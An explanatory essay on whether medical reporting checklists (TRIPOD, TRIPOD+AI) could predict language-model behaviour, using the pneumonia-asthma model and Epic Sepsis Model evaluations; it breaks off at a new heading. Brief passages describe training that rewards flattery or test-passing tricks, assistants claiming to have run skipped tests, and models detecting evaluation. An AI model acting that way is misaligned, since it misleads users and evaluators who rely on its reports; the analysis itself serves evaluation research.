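# What reporting standards for prediction models can and cannot do for large language models

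## What reporting standards ask for, and how language models differ

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns facts about a person into the probability or value of one stated outcome. Doctors use diagnostic models to estimate whether a patient has a disease now, and prognostic models to estimate whether something will happen within a set period, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Well-known examples are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease, FRAX for fractures due to osteoporosis and EuroSCORE II for cardiac surgery. Traditionally, such a model is a regression equation that gives each fact, called a predictor, a numerical weight and combines the weighted facts into a risk.

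Medicine also has reporting standards for prediction models, which are checklists of what a study or developer must disclose. The main one is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis), which an international group of researchers and journal editors published in 2015 and replaced in 2024 with TRIPOD+AI. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also publish documents about their products. Whether an outsider could use TRIPOD-style disclosures to predict how a language model will behave depends on the purpose of each checklist item and how much of that purpose still applies when the model is not an equation with one outcome.

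### Why medicine wrote a checklist

Before 2015, medicine had plenty of prediction models but lacked usable descriptions of them. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) drew on several literature reviews, including one of 47 reports of new cancer models, one of 39 reports of models for type 2 diabetes and one of 71 reports from six leading medical journals. All three found poor reporting. Authors often left out which predictors they had tried, how they had dealt with missing data and how they had arrived at the final model.

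To test a published model on new patients (external validation, or external evaluation), a researcher computes the original model's prediction for each patient and compares it with what happened, which is impossible if its report omits the formula. The reviews also found small datasets and weak statistics, and Collins and colleagues thought it fortunate that so few of the published models had been widely used in clinical practice.

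A literature search produced 129 possible entries for the TRIPOD checklist, which a steering committee merged into 76. Twenty-four experts reviewed these one by one at a three-day meeting in Oxford in June 2011. The published checklist has 22 numbered items, or 37 entries counting subitems. Six of the 37 apply only to studies that build a model, and six only to studies that test one. The checklist was designed mainly for regression, because most people built models that way at the time.

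The original TRIPOD standard was hard to apply to machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) explains that the newer methods typically do not produce a simple equation, and sometimes even the predictors are unclear. Models had also become much easier to produce, and in the first year of the covid-19 pandemic researchers published at least 731 studies of diagnostic and prognostic models for the disease. After two rounds of surveys, with 170 and then 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting in July 2022, the group settled on 27 items with 52 subitems. The new version covers both regression and machine learning. It adds a section on open science and an item on patient involvement, and many of its entries address fairness between groups of patients.

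The checklist follows the order of a journal article. Sorted by purpose, most of its entries fall into eight groups.

| Purpose | What a study has to disclose | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Target population, place in the care of patients, intended users and the expertise they need, what to do with poor or missing inputs | 3b, 27a–b |
| Data | Sources, dates, setting, eligibility of participants, preparation, sample size, missing values, differences between the data for building and for testing | 5a–7, 10, 11, 16, 20a–c |
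| Outcome | The event to predict, its time horizon, how and by whom it was assessed, the form of the output | 8a–c, 15 |
| Model building | Choice and definition of predictors, type of model, all building steps, any steps taken for fairness | 9a–c, 12a–c, 13, 14, 21 |
| Full model | Enough detail to make predictions for new people | 12g, 22 |
| Performance | The measures chosen, and results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | 12d–e, 23a–b |
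| Updating | Any change to the model that followed from testing, and its results | 12f, 24 |
| Openness | Funding, conflicts of interest, protocol, registration, availability of data and code | 18a–f |

The remaining entries deal with the title, abstract, background and objectives, ethical approval, patient involvement and the discussion.

Collins and colleagues state that they did not consider language models while developing the guideline and that it is aimed primarily at non-generative models, though they expected many of its principles to apply to language models too. The EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement* page, part of a register of health reporting guidelines, now lists a separate guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that use large language models.

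### Reporting is not appraisal

A study can satisfy every item on the TRIPOD checklist and still describe a bad model. Both versions of TRIPOD state that the recommendations do not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, and that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. The 2015 group acknowledged an implicit expectation that authors would have a suitable design and would have run certain analyses, because otherwise they would have little to report, but it did not make this a requirement.

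A companion tool for judging quality, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), contains 34 questions for an assessor, 16 on how a team developed the model and 18 on how it evaluated the result. The questions fall under four headings: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. For example, a team that drops every patient who lacks a blood test, says so, and gives its reasons has complied with item 11 of TRIPOD+AI, which requires a description of how missing data were handled and reasons for any omission. An assessor using PROBAST+AI has to decide whether that handling was appropriate, and may well decide that it was not.

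The assessor still needs the report. PROBAST+AI includes the answer "no information" for when a report gives too little detail to permit a judgement, and enough of these answers leave the overall rating at "unclear". Completeness of reporting is scored separately from quality, using a system that *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) updates for the new checklist.

Moons and colleagues compare building a model to manufacturing a drug or device, in that it happens once, whereas evaluation can happen many times. An assessor can therefore judge performance figures by how carefully the model was evaluated, however well or badly it was built. This means outsiders may still be able to test a language model whose makers disclose little about how they built it.

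### How a language model gets its behaviour

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The adjustable strengths of these connections are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The developer first collects and filters an enormous quantity of text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the real continuation a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this goes on for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but continues text and does not yet act as an assistant.

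Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely and penalised answers less likely. The reward may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, which suits mathematics and computer code because a program can test whether the answer is right. Developers typically alternate between this training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They then combine the model with other parts (filters, tools, a chat interface, standing instructions known as a system prompt) and keep adjusting it after release.

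In this sequence, no one writes a rule that determines what the model does when a user is mistaken or a programming task is impossible. Developers do write down what they want, sometimes at length, but such a document takes effect only through the examples and rewards of training, or as text that the model reads and may or may not follow. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, which may not be what the developer intended. If the people who rate answers tend to like being agreed with, training can strengthen flattery. If the reward depends on passing a test, training can strengthen tricks that pass the test without solving the problem. Honesty, flattery, cheating on tasks and going beyond instructions are alignment-relevant behaviours because they show whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

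A few developers are highly transparent, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated.

### No readable parameters, no single outcome, no fixed population

Readers can interpret each parameter in a regression equation. The coefficient for age shows how much the predicted risk changes with each extra year when the other predictors are held constant, and a clinician can object if it seems implausible. A single weight in a language model cannot be interpreted this way. Publishing all the weights is very useful because it lets other people run the model, but nobody can tell by reading them whether its answers flatter users.

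Interpretability researchers have tried to recover a readable account of how a language model works from its weights, but two leading teams have recently turned away from the most ambitious form of that project. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had long focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of the Google DeepMind team, describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. These changes do not prove that full understanding is out of reach, and both teams still study what happens inside models.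 For now, though, developers cannot publish anything for a language model that serves the purpose a table of coefficients serves for a risk score.

Unreadable parameters alone would be a smaller problem. TRIPOD+AI already covers deep-learning models whose parameters nobody can interpret, and a hospital can still check such a model because it predicts a single stated outcome. If the model assigns each of a hundred patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about twenty of them should develop it. This agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration, and the hospital can check it without knowing what is inside the model.

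A general-purpose language model has no single outcome to check in this way. It summarises letters, writes code, answers medical questions and argues with its users, so it has no definite outcome to report under item 8a of TRIPOD+AI, which requires a definition of the predicted outcome and its time horizon. An evaluator can choose one behaviour and measure it, such as the share of false statements in answers to a thousand questions. But that outcome is the evaluator's choice, and a good score on it does not show how the same model behaves when someone asks it to fix a failing program.

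Language models also have no defined population of inputs. A clinical study states who was eligible and compares the people in the test data with those in the data used to develop the model, so readers can judge whether the results apply to patients at another hospital. Language models receive whatever people type, along with documents, web pages, the output of other programs and the system prompts of thousands of companies. There is no list of possible conversations from which to draw a representative sample. A developer could sample its past traffic, which would help, but new users and uses would keep changing the population.

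If a prediction model's equation is readable, a reader can work out its prediction for any patient, including kinds of patient nobody has tested it on. If the model is opaque but has one outcome and a defined population, an outsider can still measure how well it predicts that outcome in that population. A language model has no readable equation, single outcome or defined population, so readers must rely more on whatever else the developer discloses.

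### A test for disclosure items

A reader can sort the items on any checklist by asking whether two models with the same true and complete answer to an item can still differ in the behaviour of interest.

Two risk scores with the same full equation give every patient the same prediction. If we know only that both are logistic regressions (a common type of equation for yes-or-no outcomes), their predictions could differ for every patient. Now suppose two developers truthfully describe their chatbots in the same way, as a neural network pre-trained on web text, then trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. If one developer's raters rewarded agreement with the user and the other's marked it down, the first chatbot may flatter constantly and the second hardly at all, even though their descriptions on the reporting form are identical.

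An item is *constraining* if a true and complete answer rules out some behaviour or lets an outsider check a claim about it. An item is *empty* if the behaviour in question could still be anything after a developer answers truthfully and in full. Models with the same answer can nearly always still differ in behaviour, so an item is more constraining the more its answer narrows the range of possible behaviour. An item can also be constraining if its answer rules out nothing by itself but gives outsiders a way to investigate. For example, "Anyone may query the model through this interface" can be true of both honest and dishonest models, but it lets an outsider tell them apart.

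Whether an item is empty also depends on the behaviour in question. A list of the languages in the training data may help readers narrow down which languages a model handles well, but not whether it lies. It would be a mistake to call an item empty without naming the behaviour.

Reporting items fail for language models in different ways and need different fixes. Some items cannot be answered at all. For example, a general chatbot has no specific outcome to predict, so nobody can report the outcome's time horizon. TRIPOD+AI allows authors to state clearly that information is unknown or irrelevant. This is sensible for the occasional unusual study, but for a language model it could fill much of the form with such statements. Fixing this requires new items written for language models.

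Other items can be answered in full without giving any information about the model's behaviour. Entry 18e requires details of the availability of the study data, and "the data are not available" is a complete reply. The two chatbots with the same training description are another example. Asking for more detail may not help, since a chatbot that flatters users can fit a long description as well as a short one. A better item would require a result, or access that lets someone else obtain one.

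The remaining problem is that some items apply only if the analysis was done. TRIPOD+AI requires results on how performance varies between clusters such as hospitals "if examined", and several entries in the 2015 checklist apply only "if done". This does little harm in a journal article, because reviewers can ask for the missing analysis. A developer that publishes its own account has no such reviewer. However its model behaves, a company that ran no tests for deception would fully comply with an item that reads "report the results of any tests for deception".

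## What a published risk equation lets a reader check

The full equation is the most constraining item on a medical checklist, because it fixes the prediction for every possible patient. Here is an example with invented coefficients, for the risk that a hospital patient with pneumonia will die:

log-odds of death = −6.0 + 0.05 × age in years + 0.8 (if blood pressure is low) − 0.7 (if the patient has asthma)

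The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Regression models for yes-or-no outcomes use log-odds because a sum of terms can come to any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. This formula converts the sum back into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a risk of 50%, and log-odds of −2.2 to about 10%. For a 70-year-old with low blood pressure and no asthma, the log-odds are −6.0 + 3.5 + 0.8 = −1.7, which corresponds to a risk of 15.4%. If the same patient has asthma, the log-odds fall to −2.4 and the risk to 8.3%.

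### Checks that need only the equation and some patients

Anyone can repeat this calculation for any patient. If a hospital's software shows 25% for the 70-year-old without asthma, either the software or the published report contains a mistake. A reader can also work out limits on the model's predictions without testing it on anyone. For example, this equation never gives a patient aged 100 or younger a risk above 45%.

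A reader can also check each coefficient separately. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the predicted odds change, so low blood pressure multiplies the odds of death by about 2.2 and asthma halves them. Since 0.7 is fourteen times 0.05, having asthma lowers the predicted risk as much as being fourteen years younger. Asthma affects the airways and pneumonia infects the lungs, so a doctor would want to know why the asthma coefficient is negative.

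The constant, −6.0, is called the intercept and sets the general level of risk. Suppose a second hospital has treated 200 seventy-year-olds with low blood pressure and no asthma. The equation predicts about 31 deaths among them, but only 20 died. That death rate of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2, which is 0.5 below the equation's −1.7. If the hospital finds the same gap in its other groups of patients, it can change the intercept to −6.5 and leave the rest of the equation unchanged. A statistician would estimate the shift from all the patients at once. If the gap appears only among the oldest patients, the coefficient for age is more likely to be wrong than the intercept.

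Comparing 31 with 20 is a small test of calibration. For a full test, Collins and colleagues recommend a graph of predicted against observed risk, on which a well-calibrated model's curve stays close to the diagonal. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Changing the intercept moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount and does not change their order, so the AUC stays the same. A model can therefore have an excellent AUC and still give every patient a risk that is far too high.

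A hospital could test an opaque program's calibration and correct the overall level of its predicted risks. But someone would notice the odd sign for asthma only by seeing the coefficient, or by suspecting asthma in advance and comparing patients with and without it.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The negative coefficient for asthma is based on a real finding. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would save money and be more comfortable for people with mild cases. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers built the models on 9,847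 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

The models were about equally accurate. When Cooper and colleagues used each model to select the roughly 30% of patients most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. The models differed much more in size. The smallest had ten parameters and the neural network had about 600. Even at that size, Cooper and colleagues thought it was difficult to tell what a trained network had learned by inspecting it.

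Another of the eight methods produced if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), give the example that a patient with systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the method also produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, but the papers from the 1990s use other rules as illustrations, so the evidence for the asthma rule is this later account.

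The rule correctly described the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But the project was meant to decide who could stay at home, and a program that followed the rule would have denied asthmatics the treatment that had reduced their deaths.

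The team decided against using the neural network on patients. It had been more accurate than logistic regression on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77, but its lead was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The researchers reasoned that if the rule-learning program had learned the asthma pattern, the network had surely learned it too. They could have repaired that by retraining the network without asthmatics or removing asthma from its inputs, among other ways, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns they didn't know about. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then have learned to associate pregnancy with low risk. The team used logistic regression instead. That model also had a negative weight for asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

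This is a good argument for readable models, provided someone reads them thoroughly. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same patients. It adds up 56 terms, made up of one curve for each predictor and a heat map for some pairs of predictors. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar ones that the original team had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

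A model with more terms is harder to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' second model of the same kind, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. Each term was as readable as before, but the researchers did not go through them all. Instead, they explained the predictions for three individual patients.

Testing the model on more hospital patients would probably not have exposed the problem. Wherever doctors sent asthmatics to intensive care, asthmatics would have died less often, just as the model predicted, and its calibration would have looked fine. The error would appear only once patients with asthma stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues stated that they had data only on inpatients and had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues gave the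 same warning. Both papers fully disclosed the source of their data, which gave readers a reason for caution but did not point to asthma. The TRIPOD+AI item closest to this problem is 6c, which requires details of any treatments that participants received and how the analysis handled them. A reader who learned from those details that asthmatics usually went to intensive care could have guessed that this care explained their lower death rate.

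### What the coefficients do not mean

A coefficient describes an association in the data. In the invented equation, the asthma coefficient of −0.7 means that, among patients of the same age and blood pressure who received the usual care, those with asthma had half the odds of dying of those without it. It does not mean that asthma protects anyone, or that patients with asthma would do well with less care.

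Whether such a coefficient is a mistake depends on what the model is for. In slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) described the unedited pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, and the negative coefficient is right for that purpose. A reader therefore needs to know the intended use before judging the equation, which is one reason the checklist requires both.

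Repairing the equation is also difficult. Deleting the asthma term raises the 70-year-old's predicted risk back to 15.4%, the same as for a patient without asthma. If the true risk at home is higher than that, the term should be positive, but data from inpatients cannot show how large it should be, so the number would have to come from a doctor's judgement or another study. Another option is to remove asthma from the data and refit the model, but Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining terms change when a correlated predictor is added or removed. Wheezing, which was also among the 46 predictors, could take over part of asthma's effect and make some asthmatics look safe again.

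Readers are likely to question a coefficient only if it looks wrong. Suppose low blood pressure would add 1.6 to the log-odds of the outcome if patients received no special treatment, but intensive treatment reduces this to 0.8. The published coefficient is then half of what it should be for deciding whether to send patients home, but a doctor would probably accept it because it has the expected sign and a believable size.

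The 2015 pneumonia model contains a term that reflects doctors' habits. It assigns a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. The dataset used the same code for a missing result and a normal one, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who seem healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, a missing result would no longer indicate that a patient had seemed healthy. The model also shows a small jump in risk at age 67, which Caruana and colleagues could question only because they could see the curve for age. They could not tell whether the jump came from retirement, a change of insurance, some other variable or chance.

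### From coefficients to an interface

Item 15a of the 2015 TRIPOD checklist required authors to present the full model, meaning "all regression coefficients" and the intercept (or, for survival models, the baseline survival at a given time). Item 15b required them to explain how to use the model.

In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) applied the 2015 checklist to 152 machine learning studies. They treated item 15a, the entry on regression coefficients, as inapplicable to 36 of them and concluded that it needed updating.

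Item 22 of TRIPOD+AI requires details of the full model but accepts them in a wider range of forms: "formula, code, object, application programming interface". An object is a file that contains the fitted model. An application programming interface, or API, is a service that receives a patient's data from another program and sends back a prediction. The aim is to let other people evaluate the model and use it to make predictions for new patients. This was a sensible change, since a hospital can do more with a working copy of a neural network than with a printout of its weights.

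However, a reader can do more with some of the four forms than with others. With a formula, a reader can make all the checks above. With code or an object, outsiders can run the model on their own patients, keep a copy and study its internals, but they may still be unable to read it as they would a formula. The released weights of a language model are an object in this sense. An API only lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs, and its owner can change the model behind it or shut it down.

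The difference would hardly matter for the invented equation, because four well-chosen API queries would be enough to work out all four numbers. With a neural network, a tester can add asthma to one patient's record and see the risk fall, but the effect may be different for a patient who is older or has cancer, and no short series of queries covers every combination. The tester also has to think of checking asthma, whereas someone reading the coefficients will see the minus sign without having suspected anything. Under the new wording, a reader can still test a model but is no longer guaranteed to be able to find a problem nobody was looking for.

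Item 22 also requires authors to state any restrictions on access or reuse, and gives "proprietary" as an example. The item's stated aim implies that outsiders should be able to obtain predictions even from a proprietary model. Yet researchers could describe their network in general terms, call it proprietary and claim to have met the requirement. The 2015 wording left less room for this, because readers could see whether the paper reported the coefficients.

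### How often studies give the full model

Most published studies do not give the full model under either wording. Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 machine-learning studies published in 2018 or 2019, and counted an item as reported only if every applicable part of it was there. The typical study reported 38.7% of the items that applied to it, and only 6 of the 116 studies to which item 15a applied gave the full model. Of all 152 studies, 12.5% reported calibration and 69.7% reported discrimination. Treatment details, which might have warned a reader about asthma, were complete in 36 of 116 studies.

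By contrast, 98% described the source of their data. The source is useful to know, but it constrains a model's predictions rather little. The eight pneumonia models all had the same source and still differed in which patients they wrongly predicted would survive. Papers reported the data source most reliably and seldom gave the full risk equation, which would have determined the model's predictions completely.

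Poor reporting also occurs in studies without machine learning. Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite an earlier review of 146 such studies, in which overall adherence was 44% and authors specified their models poorly.

Two later reviews used the new checklist, TRIPOD+AI. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 31 studies of conventional statistical models against the 2015 checklist and 22 machine learning studies against TRIPOD+AI. Salama, Godinich and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, applied TRIPOD+AI to 28 studies of cancer patients and got a very different result for the full model.

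| Review | Studies | Checklist | Average adherence | Full model given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | Machine learning, all fields of medicine | TRIPOD 2015 | 38.7% (median) | 6 of 116 |
| Partheniadis and colleagues | Statistical models for covid-19 | TRIPOD 2015 | 38.1% (mean) | 4 of 31 |
| Partheniadis and colleagues | Machine learning for covid-19 | TRIPOD+AI | 28.4% (mean) | 1 of 22 |
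| Salama and colleagues | Regression and machine learning, sexual health in cancer care | TRIPOD+AI | 60% (mean) | 28 of 28 |

Item 22 is worded more loosely than item 15a, which may have contributed to the perfect score, but the wording cannot by itself explain why one review found 5% and another found 100%. The covid-19 review also used item 22, and one of its 22 studies met it. That is about the same rate as the 6 in 116 found for machine learning under the old wording.

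The samples differ in ways that could matter. In the cancer review, 18 of the 28 studies used regression, the most common method, and a regression study can meet item 22 by printing its coefficients. The covid-19 studies came mostly from 2020 and 2021, when researchers were publishing in a hurry and TRIPOD+AI did not yet exist. Because there were only 22 covid-19 studies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

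The raters probably differed even more. Salama and colleagues do not explain what they accepted as a full model. Their 28 studies include some of neural networks that outline organs on scans and one that used GPT, a language model, to give patients health information. It is hard to see how all of these could have provided a complete model in the sense of item 22. None of the 28 shared code, which suggests that the raters may have accepted a description of the type of model. This evidence is not conclusive, because TRIPOD+AI treats the code for the analysis separately from the code that runs the model.

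In the covid-19 review, a single reviewer scored most of the studies, after reaching more than 90% agreement with a colleague on a tenth of them. Partheniadis and colleagues also report that 42.3% of studies made their final model fully available, far more than the 12.9% and 4.5% that met the two checklist items. So even within one review, the share of studies counted as publishing a full model depends heavily on the counting rule. Isolating the effect of the new wording would require the same raters to score the same studies under both items, using a written rule for what counts as a full model.

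## How hospitals tested the Epic Sepsis Model without its formula

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's harmful reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns them of sepsis. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, released such a program, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. The model rechecks each patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

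Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, health systems commonly install sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients. The first version was a logistic regression, the same type of equation as in the pneumonia example, fitted with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Epic could have printed it as a table, but the model was proprietary, so outside researchers had no published equation to examine. Epic's accuracy figures came mainly from its internal documentation.

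### The test at Michigan

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on patients at their own hospital. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 people between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The team counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if the record met the clinical surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it contained a diagnosis code for sepsis together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this definition, 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis.

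The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. Sorting the hospitalisations by score and outcome gives these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, but only about one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. Some of the correct alerts would have been of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time.

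The Michigan team found poor calibration and an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation and elsewhere, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. HealthDay quoted the team's complaint that the spread of proprietary models had led to confidential performance documents that no independent expert had reviewed.

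### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study, objecting that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would likely produce more false alarms. It also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported both points.

The objection to the threshold is reasonable about false alarms. But a higher threshold cannot catch more cases, so the model would still have missed at least 67% of sepsis cases. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank patients.

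Even a mediocre score might save lives if it prompts staff to look at patients again. In a later before-and-after comparison at a single hospital, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% among patients who had high scores and had not yet received suitable antibiotics. The drop is encouraging, but other changes at the hospital during the same period could have contributed to it.

Most of the disagreement seems to have come from how the two sides defined sepsis, including its onset and timing. Epic had used billing codes, and Singh objected that services and hospitals bill differently. But he said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's figures could therefore have been accurate for the outcome it chose but misleading for a hospital that wanted early warnings.

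### Why the score looked better than it was

The timing matters because a patient's record changes once a doctor suspects sepsis. The doctor orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics, and a program that uses these orders can give the patient a high score without detecting anything the doctor missed. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on a later evaluation, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' suspicions in this way, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

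Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as predictors among the likely reasons the first version performed poorly. Anyone reading the full equation would have seen a term for antibiotics and could have questioned it immediately, as with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Without the equation, outsiders could still measure how badly the score performed, but they needed further studies to find out why.

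A single external evaluation would have been a poor guide to how the model would perform elsewhere. Researchers who examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments, and Wong and colleagues cite it as another study that found poor performance. Across the published tests, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction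 Model of Sepsis*.

### A second version, different at every hospital

Epic released a new version in 2022 that replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees. This method adds up the results of many small decision trees and is much harder to interpret than a single equation. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new model was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and each hospital trains it on local data.

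Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set each system's threshold so that the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold needed | AUC | Flagged encounters that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
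| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version clearly outperformed the old one, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. It still performed fairly well, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Epic's own figures, which its employees gave the researchers in a video meeting, were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time Epic's range overlapped with the researchers' range.

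False alarms remained common. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The Michigan researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases for this reason, so the AUC covers only the rest.

Local training makes the results harder to apply elsewhere. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three hospitals, and each hospital was in effect testing its own model. Wong and colleagues could not say how well the model works without local training. They recommend that every hospital run its own test. This is good advice, but a hospital with few sepsis cases will get a rather uncertain result.

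By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original despite these findings.

### Four things that made the test possible

The Michigan researchers did not need the model's coefficients to measure its performance because they knew the one outcome it was supposed to predict and which patients it had scored, the hospital had recorded what happened to those patients, and the model's equation stayed the same throughout. External evaluation can replace readable parameters for this purpose when all four conditions hold, but most of them do not hold for a general-purpose assistant's honesty.

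Researchers can choose one definition of sepsis, apply it to every patient and repeat the analysis with another, even though doctors disagree about the exact definition. Honesty in a language model covers too many kinds of behaviour for one definition. An assistant may invent a reference, claim to have run a test it skipped, or hide its doubts about an answer. A false answer may also be an ordinary mistake, so counting false answers measures accuracy and honesty together.

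Michigan had a known population to test the model on because it could list everyone admitted between two dates. A general-purpose assistant has no such population, but a company that uses one for customer service could record all of its own conversations and draw a random sample. Its findings might not apply to a company that uses the same assistant to write software.

Hospitals record laboratory results and treatments for patient care, and researchers can use these records later. However, under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics, so untreated cases go uncounted. An alert may also prompt those orders and make the model look more accurate. By contrast, most conversations with an assistant leave no record of whether its answers were true. The main exception is work that leaves a log. If an assistant reports that it ran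 all the tests on a program, an evaluator can check the log.

**A fixed score.** The first Epic model gives two patients with identical records the same score. Assistants usually generate text partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently each time. Evaluators can deal with this by asking repeatedly, but the answers may also change if the system prompt differs or the developer replaces the model. Keeping the model fixed is the easiest of the four to arrange, since a developer can release the weights or keep a dated version available for testing.

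Before testing an assistant's honesty, an evaluator has to define the outcome, assemble the sample and often prepare the correct answers. Outside testers of language models do this, but their work is harder than testing a sepsis score because some models can detect that they are being tested.

### A federal label for predictive tools

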